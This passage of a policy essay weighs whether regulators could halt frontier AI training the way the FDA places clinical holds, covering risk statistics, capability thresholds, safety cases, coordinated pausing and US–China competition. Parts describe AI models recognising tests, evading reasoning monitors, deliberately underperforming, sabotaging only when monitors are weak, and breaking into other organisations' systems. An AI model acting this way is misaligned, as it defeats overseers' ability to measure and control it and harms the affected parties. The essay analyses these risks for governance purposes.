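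Carpenter and Ezell argue that these methods suit drugs because regulators mostly know which harms to look for, and because trials make those harms likely to appear often enough to study with ordinary statistics. For example, many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have spent decades measuring liver damage and know how often it leads to a transplant or death.

### Why the arithmetic fails for a rare catastrophe

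Suppose each increase in a model's abilities carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Even if a developer could repeat each increase three or six times, the 3+3 rule would let it continue more than 99.99 percent of the time. The rule also lets a trial raise the dose after one severe reaction in six patients, because doctors can usually treat the patient and learn from the case, but one catastrophe in six attempts would be unacceptable.

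The rule of three looks more promising because a developer can run a model millions of times. A million test runs without an attempted escape would give an upper limit of 3 attempts per million runs. But if customers then gave the model a billion tasks, that limit would still allow 3,000 attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. Suppose the million runs consist of 1,000 tasks with 1,000 attempts at each, and the model's behaviour depends mainly on the task. The developer then has closer to 1,000 independent cases, and the upper limit rises from 3 in a million to about 3 in 1,000.

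Test runs also need to resemble the situations that matter. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's first search found intrusions in about 1 test run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 in 12. Both rates may be right, since AISI ran a different kind of test and also counted lesser misbehaviour. But a regulator could not use either rate to predict what a new model would do in an untested setting.

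There are no repeated cases of a true catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell point out that officials may be unable to put a probability on some AI risks and may not even have imagined others. They compare red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that financial institutions underwent before 2008, which did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. But they also argue that being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule, and that a regulator should consider how people would respond to a developing disaster.

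Nuclear and aviation engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. An AI developer could try the same. If a model attempted sabotage in 1 run in 10,000 and a monitor missed 1 attempt in 100, undetected sabotage would occur in 1 run in a million. This calculation works only if the two failures are independent. Unlike a valve, which cannot choose when to fail, a model might be able to tell when the monitor was weak and attempt sabotage only then, in which case it would succeed in nearly 1 run in 10,000.

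### Capability as a surrogate endpoint

Developers cannot count catastrophes, so they measure whether a model has the abilities that would make one possible. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards or a stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. The US government has been slower to set a standard. In August, Axios reported that a White House framework for testing models before release had not defined what counts as a sufficient national risk.

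In medical terms, a dangerous capability is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about because it is quicker or easier to observe. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for strokes. Surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die suddenly. When researchers tested two of the drugs against a placebo, they found that the drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

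To validate a surrogate, researchers check across many treatments whether changes in the surrogate reliably predict changes in the outcome, which requires data on a large number of strokes or deaths. AI researchers have no catastrophes to compare with their test scores, and waiting for some would be absurd. They can instead check the steps between a test score and a disaster: whether a model that scores well helps a real person do the real task, whether that person could manage the rest of the plan, and whether the developer's safeguards would hinder them.

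In cybersecurity, there are few steps to check between a test result and real harm, because breaking into a well-defended system in a test is very close to that harm. By 1 September, OpenAI had moved from suspecting that Astra had reached the Critical level to concluding that it had.

The evidence was fairly direct. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer underneath, and combined several flaws in a well-defended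 operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

OpenAI still had to make a judgement, because one way of meeting its definition requires attacks on "many" well-defended systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. Even so, a regulator could reasonably start a hold based on evidence like this, because a working attack proves that the model can carry one out.

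Biology is harder to test, because testers will not ask a model to make a weapon to see whether it works. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model at the lower, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and admitted that the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

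In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. A regulator applying Anthropic's thresholds would have faced three borderline decisions in a row and had no measurement that could settle any of them.

Anthropic added restrictions before it had a clear answer. According to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5, the more widely available version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues from the same launch that developers make many real decisions before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. It proposes adding warning levels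 between the existing thresholds, based on which obstacles to making a weapon the model removes. With these levels, a regulator that can impose partial holds could limit some uses of a model without first finding that the model had crossed the top threshold.

Better tests of scientific skill do not solve the problem of validation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI on several new tests that the company describes as exploratory. For one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Another measures whether a model can invent methods in computational biology, which OpenAI considers "a useful proxy" for scientific creativity that might lead to unforeseen threats. In a third, the model carries out simulated laboratory work. These tests may measure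 skill well, but nobody yet knows how much a higher score on any of them raises the chance of an attack.

### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

One missing step is testing whether a model that does well on biology tests can help a beginner in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with a randomised controlled trial, the method drug companies use. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

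The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, although the virus they worked with was a type common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The researchers set precise criteria for success. In the cell culture task, for instance, a participant had to transfer a line of human cells three times in a row and keep more than 85 percent of them alive. The judges did not know who had used AI.

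The main endpoint was completion of three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent), but the difference just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference.

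AI may have made a difference that the trial missed. So few people finished that the 95 percent confidence interval for the main result runs from a 76 percent reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. A trial of this size would probably have missed a true doubling of the success rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting one, it would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as it had.

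Other results point to a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the plausible range included no benefit. People with AI also got further on average. More of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

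Anyone who had treated the models' high biology scores as a direct measure of danger would have overestimated how much the models helped beginners in 2025. But this result would not help a regulator judge Mythos 5.2, because the models in the trial are more than a year old and beginners' results reveal little about the well-resourced teams that the CB-2 threshold concerns. By the time the researchers published, about six months after the last session, developers had replaced the models. A government could fund a trial like this every year and use the results to correct its reading of the faster tests, but it could not wait for one before every decision about a training run.

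### When a model recognises the test

Alignment tests check, for example, whether a model follows the rules when breaking them would get a better result. Some produce results that resemble a count of side effects graded by severity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

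An AI model may behave better if it recognises a test, whereas a patient's liver enzymes do not improve because a blood test is coming. OpenAI uses the word metagaming for a model's reasoning about how people or software will grade, reward or monitor it. In a study of metagaming, OpenAI noted that it does no harm in itself but that a model needs it to get around monitoring. Researchers currently detect metagaming by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, but the model may not always write down this kind of reasoning.

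When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated than it had found in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argued that GPT-6 Astra had already recognised many tests, sometimes without writing that it had, and that it is safe to assume future versions always will unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction goes further than the published results, which show more awareness but not awareness in every test. Mowshowitz also took the two models' similar scores on most alignment tests as a sign of lost ground, arguing that tests become more misleading as models improve.

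OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing. Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show that Astra does this by choice, but a regulator would have to allow for the possibility. A model that passes a hacking test can certainly hack, but one that fails may be either unable to hack or hiding the ability. Test awareness therefore greatly weakens the evidence for lifting a hold but has little effect on the evidence for starting one.

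Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI now also wants auditing methods that do not depend on the model's written reasoning.

Alignment tests are also less stable than medical scales. OpenAI changed some of Astra's alignment tests within three weeks of publishing the system card. It had also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives 48 percent for a similar test. The two figures may come from different versions of the test. A regulator that required a particular score before a run could restart would first need to settle on one version of the test, and a developer could then train its next model to pass it.

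### The dispute over safety cases

No single test is enough, so many people want developers to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model will not cause unacceptable harm in a given setting. A developer might argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model would not attempt it. Auditors can then look for the weakest step in the argument.

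Other industries have long used safety cases. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require one for every offshore installation. The operator has to argue that its platform is safe because it knows the platform best, and the regulator does not need a separate rule for every design. The same reasons apply to AI because developers know far more than officials do and change their methods often. A safety case can also combine several kinds of evidence that would not be convincing alone.

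Safety cases have also failed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that the safety case was full of errors and concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Westover expects something similar to happen with AI. The paper describes a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development until it has addressed their concerns. This closely resembles a clinical hold, with the safety case as the complete response.

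One of Westover's two main objections is that the system would cover too little and act too late. Even if auditors knew exactly which deployments would cause direct harm, a spy could steal training methods from a company that never deployed anything dangerous and use them elsewhere. A plan to stop only near the point of danger also depends on being able to stop quickly. Foreign governments have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that accepts a costly pause now shows that it is serious. The system might discourage companies from releasing models or running the tests most likely to reveal bad behaviour.

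Lawmakers could address some of these objections by asking for a broader safety case. Amodei has proposed that companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks every time they start to train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, which would make theft one of the risks considered in the decision. The argument about braking distance is harder to answer, since it applies to any rule that takes effect only after there is evidence about a particular model.

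Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects the auditors to give in, so development would continue as before, but with official approval. Vague standards would also make it easy to favour some companies over others.

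The evidence on test awareness supports the claim about the science, but the prediction about auditors is less certain. If nobody can make a convincing case, a strict auditor would refuse every dangerous model, and development would stop for a long time. Westover counts an excessive pause, which could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary build powerful AI first, as a smaller risk of the system. So the main disagreement is over whether auditors would keep refusing. The FDA has refused applications from powerful companies for decades, but it has secure legal powers and established tests, which AI auditors would lack at first.

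Westover would prefer rules that do not require judging each model individually. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or stop using models made after January 2026 for such research. The government could also limit the computing power they use for it, possibly to zero. These rules would apply only while researchers developed a science of risk assessment and governments negotiated an international ban, which would last until people knew how to build powerful AI safely.

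An inspector could check a date or an amount of computing power much more easily than a safety case. But rules based on these would restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones, and someone would eventually have to decide whether the new science was good enough to end the ban.

The AI Futures Project does not oppose giving governments the power to block a model. Lifland expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment and sees many huge problems with the power, but supports it as better than trusting companies to weigh the public risks and benefits of their own work. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. These positions conflict less than they first appear to. Westover objects to relying on safety cases to set the pace of AI development, and a government could slow the whole field by other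 means while keeping the power to stop an especially dangerous run.

### Holding a run because information is missing

FDA can impose a hold simply because information is missing, as it did with Vanda, which gives supporters of a training hold a good answer to the complaint that AI lacks proper endpoints. An AI regulator with the same power could stop a training run because the developer had not tested containment or could not explain a surprising new ability. OpenAI applied much the same standard to itself in August, when it paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

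A regulator could start a hold without a mature science of AI risk, but ending one would be harder. FDA could tell Vanda which study would supply the missing information, and toxicologists know how to run such a study and interpret the result. Vanda disputed the need for the study but knew what FDA wanted.

For some AI concerns, a regulator could be just as specific. It could ask the developer to show that a test environment has no route to the internet, that monitors cover every run in which a model uses tools, or that only named people can copy the weights. Engineers can meet these requirements, and inspectors can check that they have. But no existing study could establish whether a model will stay under control once it is more capable than the people testing it, so the regulator would still have insufficient information however many tests the developer submitted.

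The evidence about Astra's hacking ability only became more worrying during the pause, as OpenAI's assessment went from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding. OpenAI restarted its largest training run anyway, relying on its new safety and security requirements. That was sensible, since a model does not become less capable while a developer studies it. But a regulator would then need a standard for safeguards to lift such a hold, because it could not lift the hold based on the capability tests that started it.

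Nobody has agreed on an acceptable level of risk. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of hostile requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that would catch some of them, so the true figure could be much lower. A regulator would still have to decide what figure was low enough. The FDA faces a similar problem with every drug, but it can weigh the risk against the benefit to the same patients and compare both with existing treatments.

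Without a standard for lifting it, a hold for missing information could become a ban that no legislature voted for, because an official can always think of one more test. If the developer is rich and the government wants the model, the regulator is just as likely to make the opposite mistake and accept almost any answer. An order that named the result needed to restart training would limit both problems. If the regulator cannot name that result, it is in effect asking for a ban, and lawmakers should debate it as one.

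A regulator could also lift a hold in stages, letting the developer train as far as the next checkpoint and then testing the model again. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints to learn how predictable and manageable its progress is. This staged approach borrows the cautious steps of a 3+3 trial but not its probabilities. It also lets the regulator count how often the developer's forecasts are badly wrong. There would be few forecasts to count, and even after ten good ones in a row, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 26 percent on the chance that the next one is bad. But a bad forecast is much less serious than a catastrophe, so a regulator could tolerate a few.

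## When one developer stops and others continue

A hold on one drug trial protects that trial's patients even if every rival continues. Suppose three companies each plan to test a similar drug on 200 people, and the drug seriously injures 5 percent of those who take it. The expected number of injuries is 10 per trial, or 30 in all. If FDA holds one trial before it begins, the expected total falls to 20, and the other two companies can't undo that unless they enroll the patients from the held trial.

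Some harm from AI training adds up in the same way. If OpenAI had stopped its cybersecurity tests in early July 2026, its models would not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever Google and Anthropic were doing. A hold on one developer works well against accidents like this.

Many supporters of a training hold worry more about a capability that would be dangerous as soon as anyone had it, such as the ability to design a new pathogen or to improve AI without human help. The important date is then when the first developer develops it. If a regulator places a hold on only the leading developer, the next one may do so first.

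### How much time a hold gains

Suppose the leading developer would reach the capability at time t, and the nearest rival outside the hold would reach it g months later. A hold of h months moves the leader's date to t + h. If the rival keeps its pace, it still arrives at t + g, so the first arrival moves by the smaller of the two numbers:

delay = min(h, g).

If the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week hold delays the arrival of a given capability by six weeks, because the leader restarts and still reaches it first. A hold of six months or two years delays it by only three months, because the rival reaches it first. If the held developer is level with a rival or behind one, the hold causes no delay.

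The formula assumes that the hold stops all progress toward the capability. If the developer's research continues, h should be the time the developer actually loses. For Anthropic's six-week postponement, that may be only a few days.

A hold on all US developers would probably leave a Chinese company as the nearest rival, and estimates of how far China trails the US vary widely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American work.

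| Nearest developer still training | Gap | Gain from a 6-week hold | Gain from a 6-month hold | Gain from a 2-year hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another US company (hypothetical) | 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 months | 3 months |
| Chinese company, Asia Society estimate | 2–3 months | 6 weeks | 2–3 months | 2–3 months |
| Chinese company, AI Futures Project estimate of the current lead | 4–8 months | 6 weeks | 4–6 months | 4–8 months |
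| Chinese company with less American work to copy, AI Futures Project estimate | About 12 months | 6 weeks | 6 months | About 12 months |

A short hold gains the same amount of time in every row of the table, so a regulator that needs six weeks to get a test environment repaired can mostly ignore foreign competition. A long hold on US companies gains about a year at best. Lifland thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and concludes that this probably requires an international agreement.

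### How rivals might respond

Rivals may speed up or slow down during the hold. If they work at s times their previous speed, they close the gap in g/s months, and the formula for the delay becomes min(h, g/s). With a three-month gap and a six-month hold, the delay falls to two months if rivals work at 1.5 times their previous speed and rises to the full six if they slow to half speed.

A hold on one company gives its competitors reasons to speed up. They can win its customers and hire its impatient researchers, and investors may put more money into a competitor that now has a chance to lead.

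But competitors also learn from the leader. They can train on its models' output, copy its published methods, or steal its secrets. The two AI Futures Project estimates imply a value for s. If China is four to eight months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, its developers would be progressing at between a third and two thirds of their present speed. That is a large slowdown, but the estimate rests on one group's judgement. The slowdown would also take time to appear, because a training hold leaves the leader's existing models on sale and rivals could keep copying them.

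### The 2003 hold on gene therapy trials

The FDA can hold a whole class of trials that share a danger, as it did in January 2003 because two children in France had become sick.

The children had X-SCID, an inherited disease that leaves infants without the white blood cells they need to fight infection. Without treatment they die in their first year. Doctors at the Necker Hospital in Paris had used a retrovirus, which inserts its genes into a cell's DNA, to carry a working gene into the children's blood stem cells. Nine of the first 11 children did well. In 2002 one of them developed a condition resembling leukaemia, and the FDA stopped enrollment in the three American trials most like the French one.

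French researchers then told FDA about a second case, roughly a month before the agency announced it, according to CBS News. On 14 January 2003, FDA put a hold on all active US trials that used retroviruses to insert genes into blood stem cells, whatever disease they were meant to treat. Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003) reprints the announcement and a Washington Post report in which FDA's Philip Noguchi estimated that the hold affected 27 trials. FDA had already stopped three others. Pollack's *Gene Therapy Trials Halted* (2003) reported that the 27 trials involved several hundred patients and that the hold was the largest such action in the field.

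FDA knew of no American patient with the same illness, but the order was justified by a risk the trials shared. Tests suggested that in both boys the new gene had landed in the wrong place and caused the cancer by disturbing a neighbouring gene. The same thing might happen in any trial using the same kind of virus in the same kind of cell. FDA offered to consider exceptions for patients with fatal or life-threatening diseases and no good alternative, provided that sponsors told every subject about the French cases and watched for leukaemia.

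British regulators looked at the same evidence and did not halt the X-SCID trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, the charity Progress Educational Trust reported. One of the ten children in that trial later developed leukaemia. In total, five of the twenty children in the Paris and London trials developed it, and one of them died. The FDA was therefore right to take two cases seriously, but the British decision was also defensible, because most of the children would otherwise have died of X-SCID.

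An AI regulator could use the same kind of order. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. In July, a regulator would have been justified in ordering all developers to pause hacking tests until they had checked their containment, because models from Anthropic and Google had already entered other organisations' systems without anyone noticing.

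A class-wide order against training runs would be harder to write. FDA could define its class by the type of virus and cell, and it had an IND on file for every trial in the class. An AI regulator without a filing requirement would have to ask companies which of their runs the order covered.

### Trials abroad and the US market

The FDA's order didn't apply to the Paris or London trials. A sponsor does not need an IND for a trial that takes place entirely abroad, so a company facing a US hold could in principle run its trial in another country.

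Some companies have gone abroad to avoid oversight. In 2016 the American company Rational Vaccines tested a herpes vaccine on about 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts without FDA's permission or an ethics board's approval. Most of the subjects were Americans who flew in for the injections. Companies usually run trials abroad for other reasons, such as lower costs and easier recruitment. By 2008, according to the US health department's inspector general, 80 percent of the drug applications that FDA approved contained data from foreign trials, and FDA had inspected fewer than 1 percent of the foreign sites.

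FDA still has influence over these trials because companies want to sell in the United States, which accounts for over 40 percent of the world's spending on medicines. Under section 312.120 of the drug rules, FDA will accept a foreign study done without an IND as support for an application only if the study was well designed and followed good clinical practice. This international standard includes review by an independent ethics committee and the informed consent of subjects. FDA must also be able to inspect the site if it needs to check the data. A company that ignores these terms may spend years on a trial and get results it can't use in its largest market. Rational Vaccines could run its trial on St Kitts, but it could not expect FDA to approve a vaccine based on that trial.

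A US law could similarly bar AI developers from selling a model in the United States unless they followed US training rules wherever they trained it. That would influence a French or Canadian developer that needed American customers. It would have much less effect on a Chinese developer that earned its money at home or published its weights for anyone to download, and none on a military programme.

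Restricting market access also comes too late to prevent the worst dangers. The FDA can wait until a company applies for approval because a drug in a foreign warehouse doesn't harm Americans, but a model in a foreign data centre can attack American computers even if its developer has no American customers.

The US government can influence foreign training before it begins, because American companies and their allies control most of the chip supply and export controls limit what China can buy. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. But the Asia Society points out that the gap between the two countries' models narrowed while Washington tightened the controls. Restricting chips limits how much a rival can train and how many copies of a model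 it can run, but it doesn't let Washington stop any particular training run.

### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

Companies could also agree to stop together, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that pauses falls behind if its rival keeps training, and a company that continues can take the lead if its rival pauses. Both therefore continue, even if each would have preferred a joint pause.

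*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities and all pause when one model fails. The model's developer would stop training it, stop work on similar models, keep them off the market and withhold related research. Other developers would be warned and do the same. They would all then study the problem, add safeguards and resume once they met set safety thresholds. Unlike the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute called for that year, this pause would depend on a test result. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

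They describe four versions of the scheme:

- Developers pause voluntarily, and public pressure is the only thing that makes them do it.
- Developers sign an agreement with one another that sets out when they will pause.
- Developers all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause when a model fails.

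Something like the voluntary version happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to stop its own cybersecurity tests. But Google took seven weeks to disclose its intrusions, which is too slow for a scheme in which each developer relies on the others' warnings.

The second version would give developers a duty to warn each other, but it could break antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett consider the most important legal obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among the leading AI companies not to develop better products looks much like one. A safety motive may not make such a promise legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges, but the court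 refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

A shared auditor would reduce the problem, because developers would exchange less information directly, but might not eliminate it. A court could treat identical contracts as a single agreement if each company signed knowing that the others would. The fourth version, a government order to stop, avoids the problem because companies that obey it are not conspiring. It is also the only one of the four that resembles a clinical hold.

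Congress could also permit an agreement without ordering a pause. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can already sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used that power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

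In a September letter, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's changed commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise since 2023 to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The revised policy still allowed for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

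That exception fits the delay formula. A company that isn't ahead gains no time by stopping.

The argument about careless rivals goes further, because it implies that a pause can do harm. Suppose the leader has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster when it reaches some capability, its rival has a 10 percent chance, and only the first arrival matters. If the leader is three months ahead and pauses for six, the rival arrives first, so the danger comes three months later but is twice as likely. The pause is worthwhile only if the world can use those three months to cut the rival's risk by at least half. A six-week pause doesn't raise the risk, because the leader still arrives first. The pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves in 2026 were mostly about that length.

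But any company can make this argument. Each believes that it is more careful than its rivals, and none has to prove it. A drug sponsor can't answer a hold by telling FDA that a competitor is running a more dangerous trial, because the agency would reasonably reply that it could hold both. An AI regulator could give the same reply about competitors in its own country, which takes away much of Anthropic's reason for refusing to stop alone, but it couldn't hold companies in China.

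In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He was more open to the idea in a post on 6 December. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause alone, but that they should join a truly global pause if China took part and others could verify it. He thought such a pause was very unlikely, especially a long one, but said "we should try".

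### Whether a US hold would help China

If the US lead over China is as short as the Asia Society thinks, a six-month stop would erase it. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), describes Amodei's warning that China would gain a geopolitical advantage if the US limited its own AI expecting China to do the same, and China did not. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead. The article adds that President Trump opposed slowing down at all, on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins.

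AI Futures Project gives several reasons to slow down anyway. China might follow, since its government also wants AI to be safe. If it didn't, the US could speed up again before losing its lead. American companies are also far from able to keep out a foreign intelligence service, so China may steal a model soon after they rush to finish it. Time spent on security could leave the US further ahead when its lead matters most.

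Parrack agrees that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it, and adds that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, Parrack estimates that this advantage makes research only about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) when the two companies' models are equally good. The US company could therefore match its rival's pace with about 29 percent of its computing power (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

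By the same figures, a US company that fell three months behind during a hold and then worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would gain 0.9 months of progress every month and catch up in a little over three months. This rough estimate fails if the rival has meanwhile reached the point where its AI improves itself very quickly, or if China obtains many more chips.

Parrack's second argument is that the US could run many more copies of a model than China. With China's computing power counted as 1, America's is 9. If China put half of its total into research and the US matched that amount, China would have 0.5 left for running models and the US would have 8.5, 17 times as much. Even if their models were equally good, the US would have far more AI workers, including more to defend its computer systems.

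These arguments make a better case for slowing research than for stopping it. Parrack writes about companies that do less research while continuing to sell their models, and a company under a complete hold gets no benefit from extra research chips until the hold ends. Mowshowitz draws the more limited conclusion, agreeing with Amodei that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

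Going slower may also delay a developer less than it seems to. OpenAI lost weeks to forced pauses in 2026 and abandoned a release over safety concerns, and Parrack notes that OpenAI has had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its models. A slower company that avoided such setbacks might finish at about the same time as a faster one that didn't.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the first country to build very powerful AI could stop everyone else from building it. If it could, losing the lead for even three months might be permanent. The Asia Society paper doubts this, predicting that competitors will copy each advance and noting that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. On that view, a temporary loss of the lead is damaging but recoverable. Nobody has good evidence either way, and a government that feared a permanent loss would be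 reluctant to hold its own companies for longer than their lead over competitors.

### Preparing for a joint slowdown

Employees of the leading AI companies have asked for the means to slow down together. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

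The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. That made it easier to sign. It was also sensible, because a government that starts designing inspections only in an emergency won't have them ready in time. The FDA had hold procedures long before it learned of the French leukaemia cases, and could act on the second case in about a month.

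As a starting point, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US officials use their new dialogue on AI with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on the same problems.

The two governments don't trust each other enough for much more at present. Amodei proposed that the US negotiate with China while tightening controls on chips and on the copying of American models, and he predicted that these measures could widen the American lead over three to five years. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from China's state press, quotes a technology commentator who called the position contradictory because it seeks China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. According to the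 blog Noahpinion, the two aims are compatible because China would be more likely to accept limits if it were clearly behind. But Chinese officials could equally decide that limits would make their disadvantage permanent.

### What inspectors would have to check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and limit later training of an existing model to 10²³. The hypothetical 100-day run described earlier would use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 120 times the first limit. The ban would last until developers could build more powerful AI safely.

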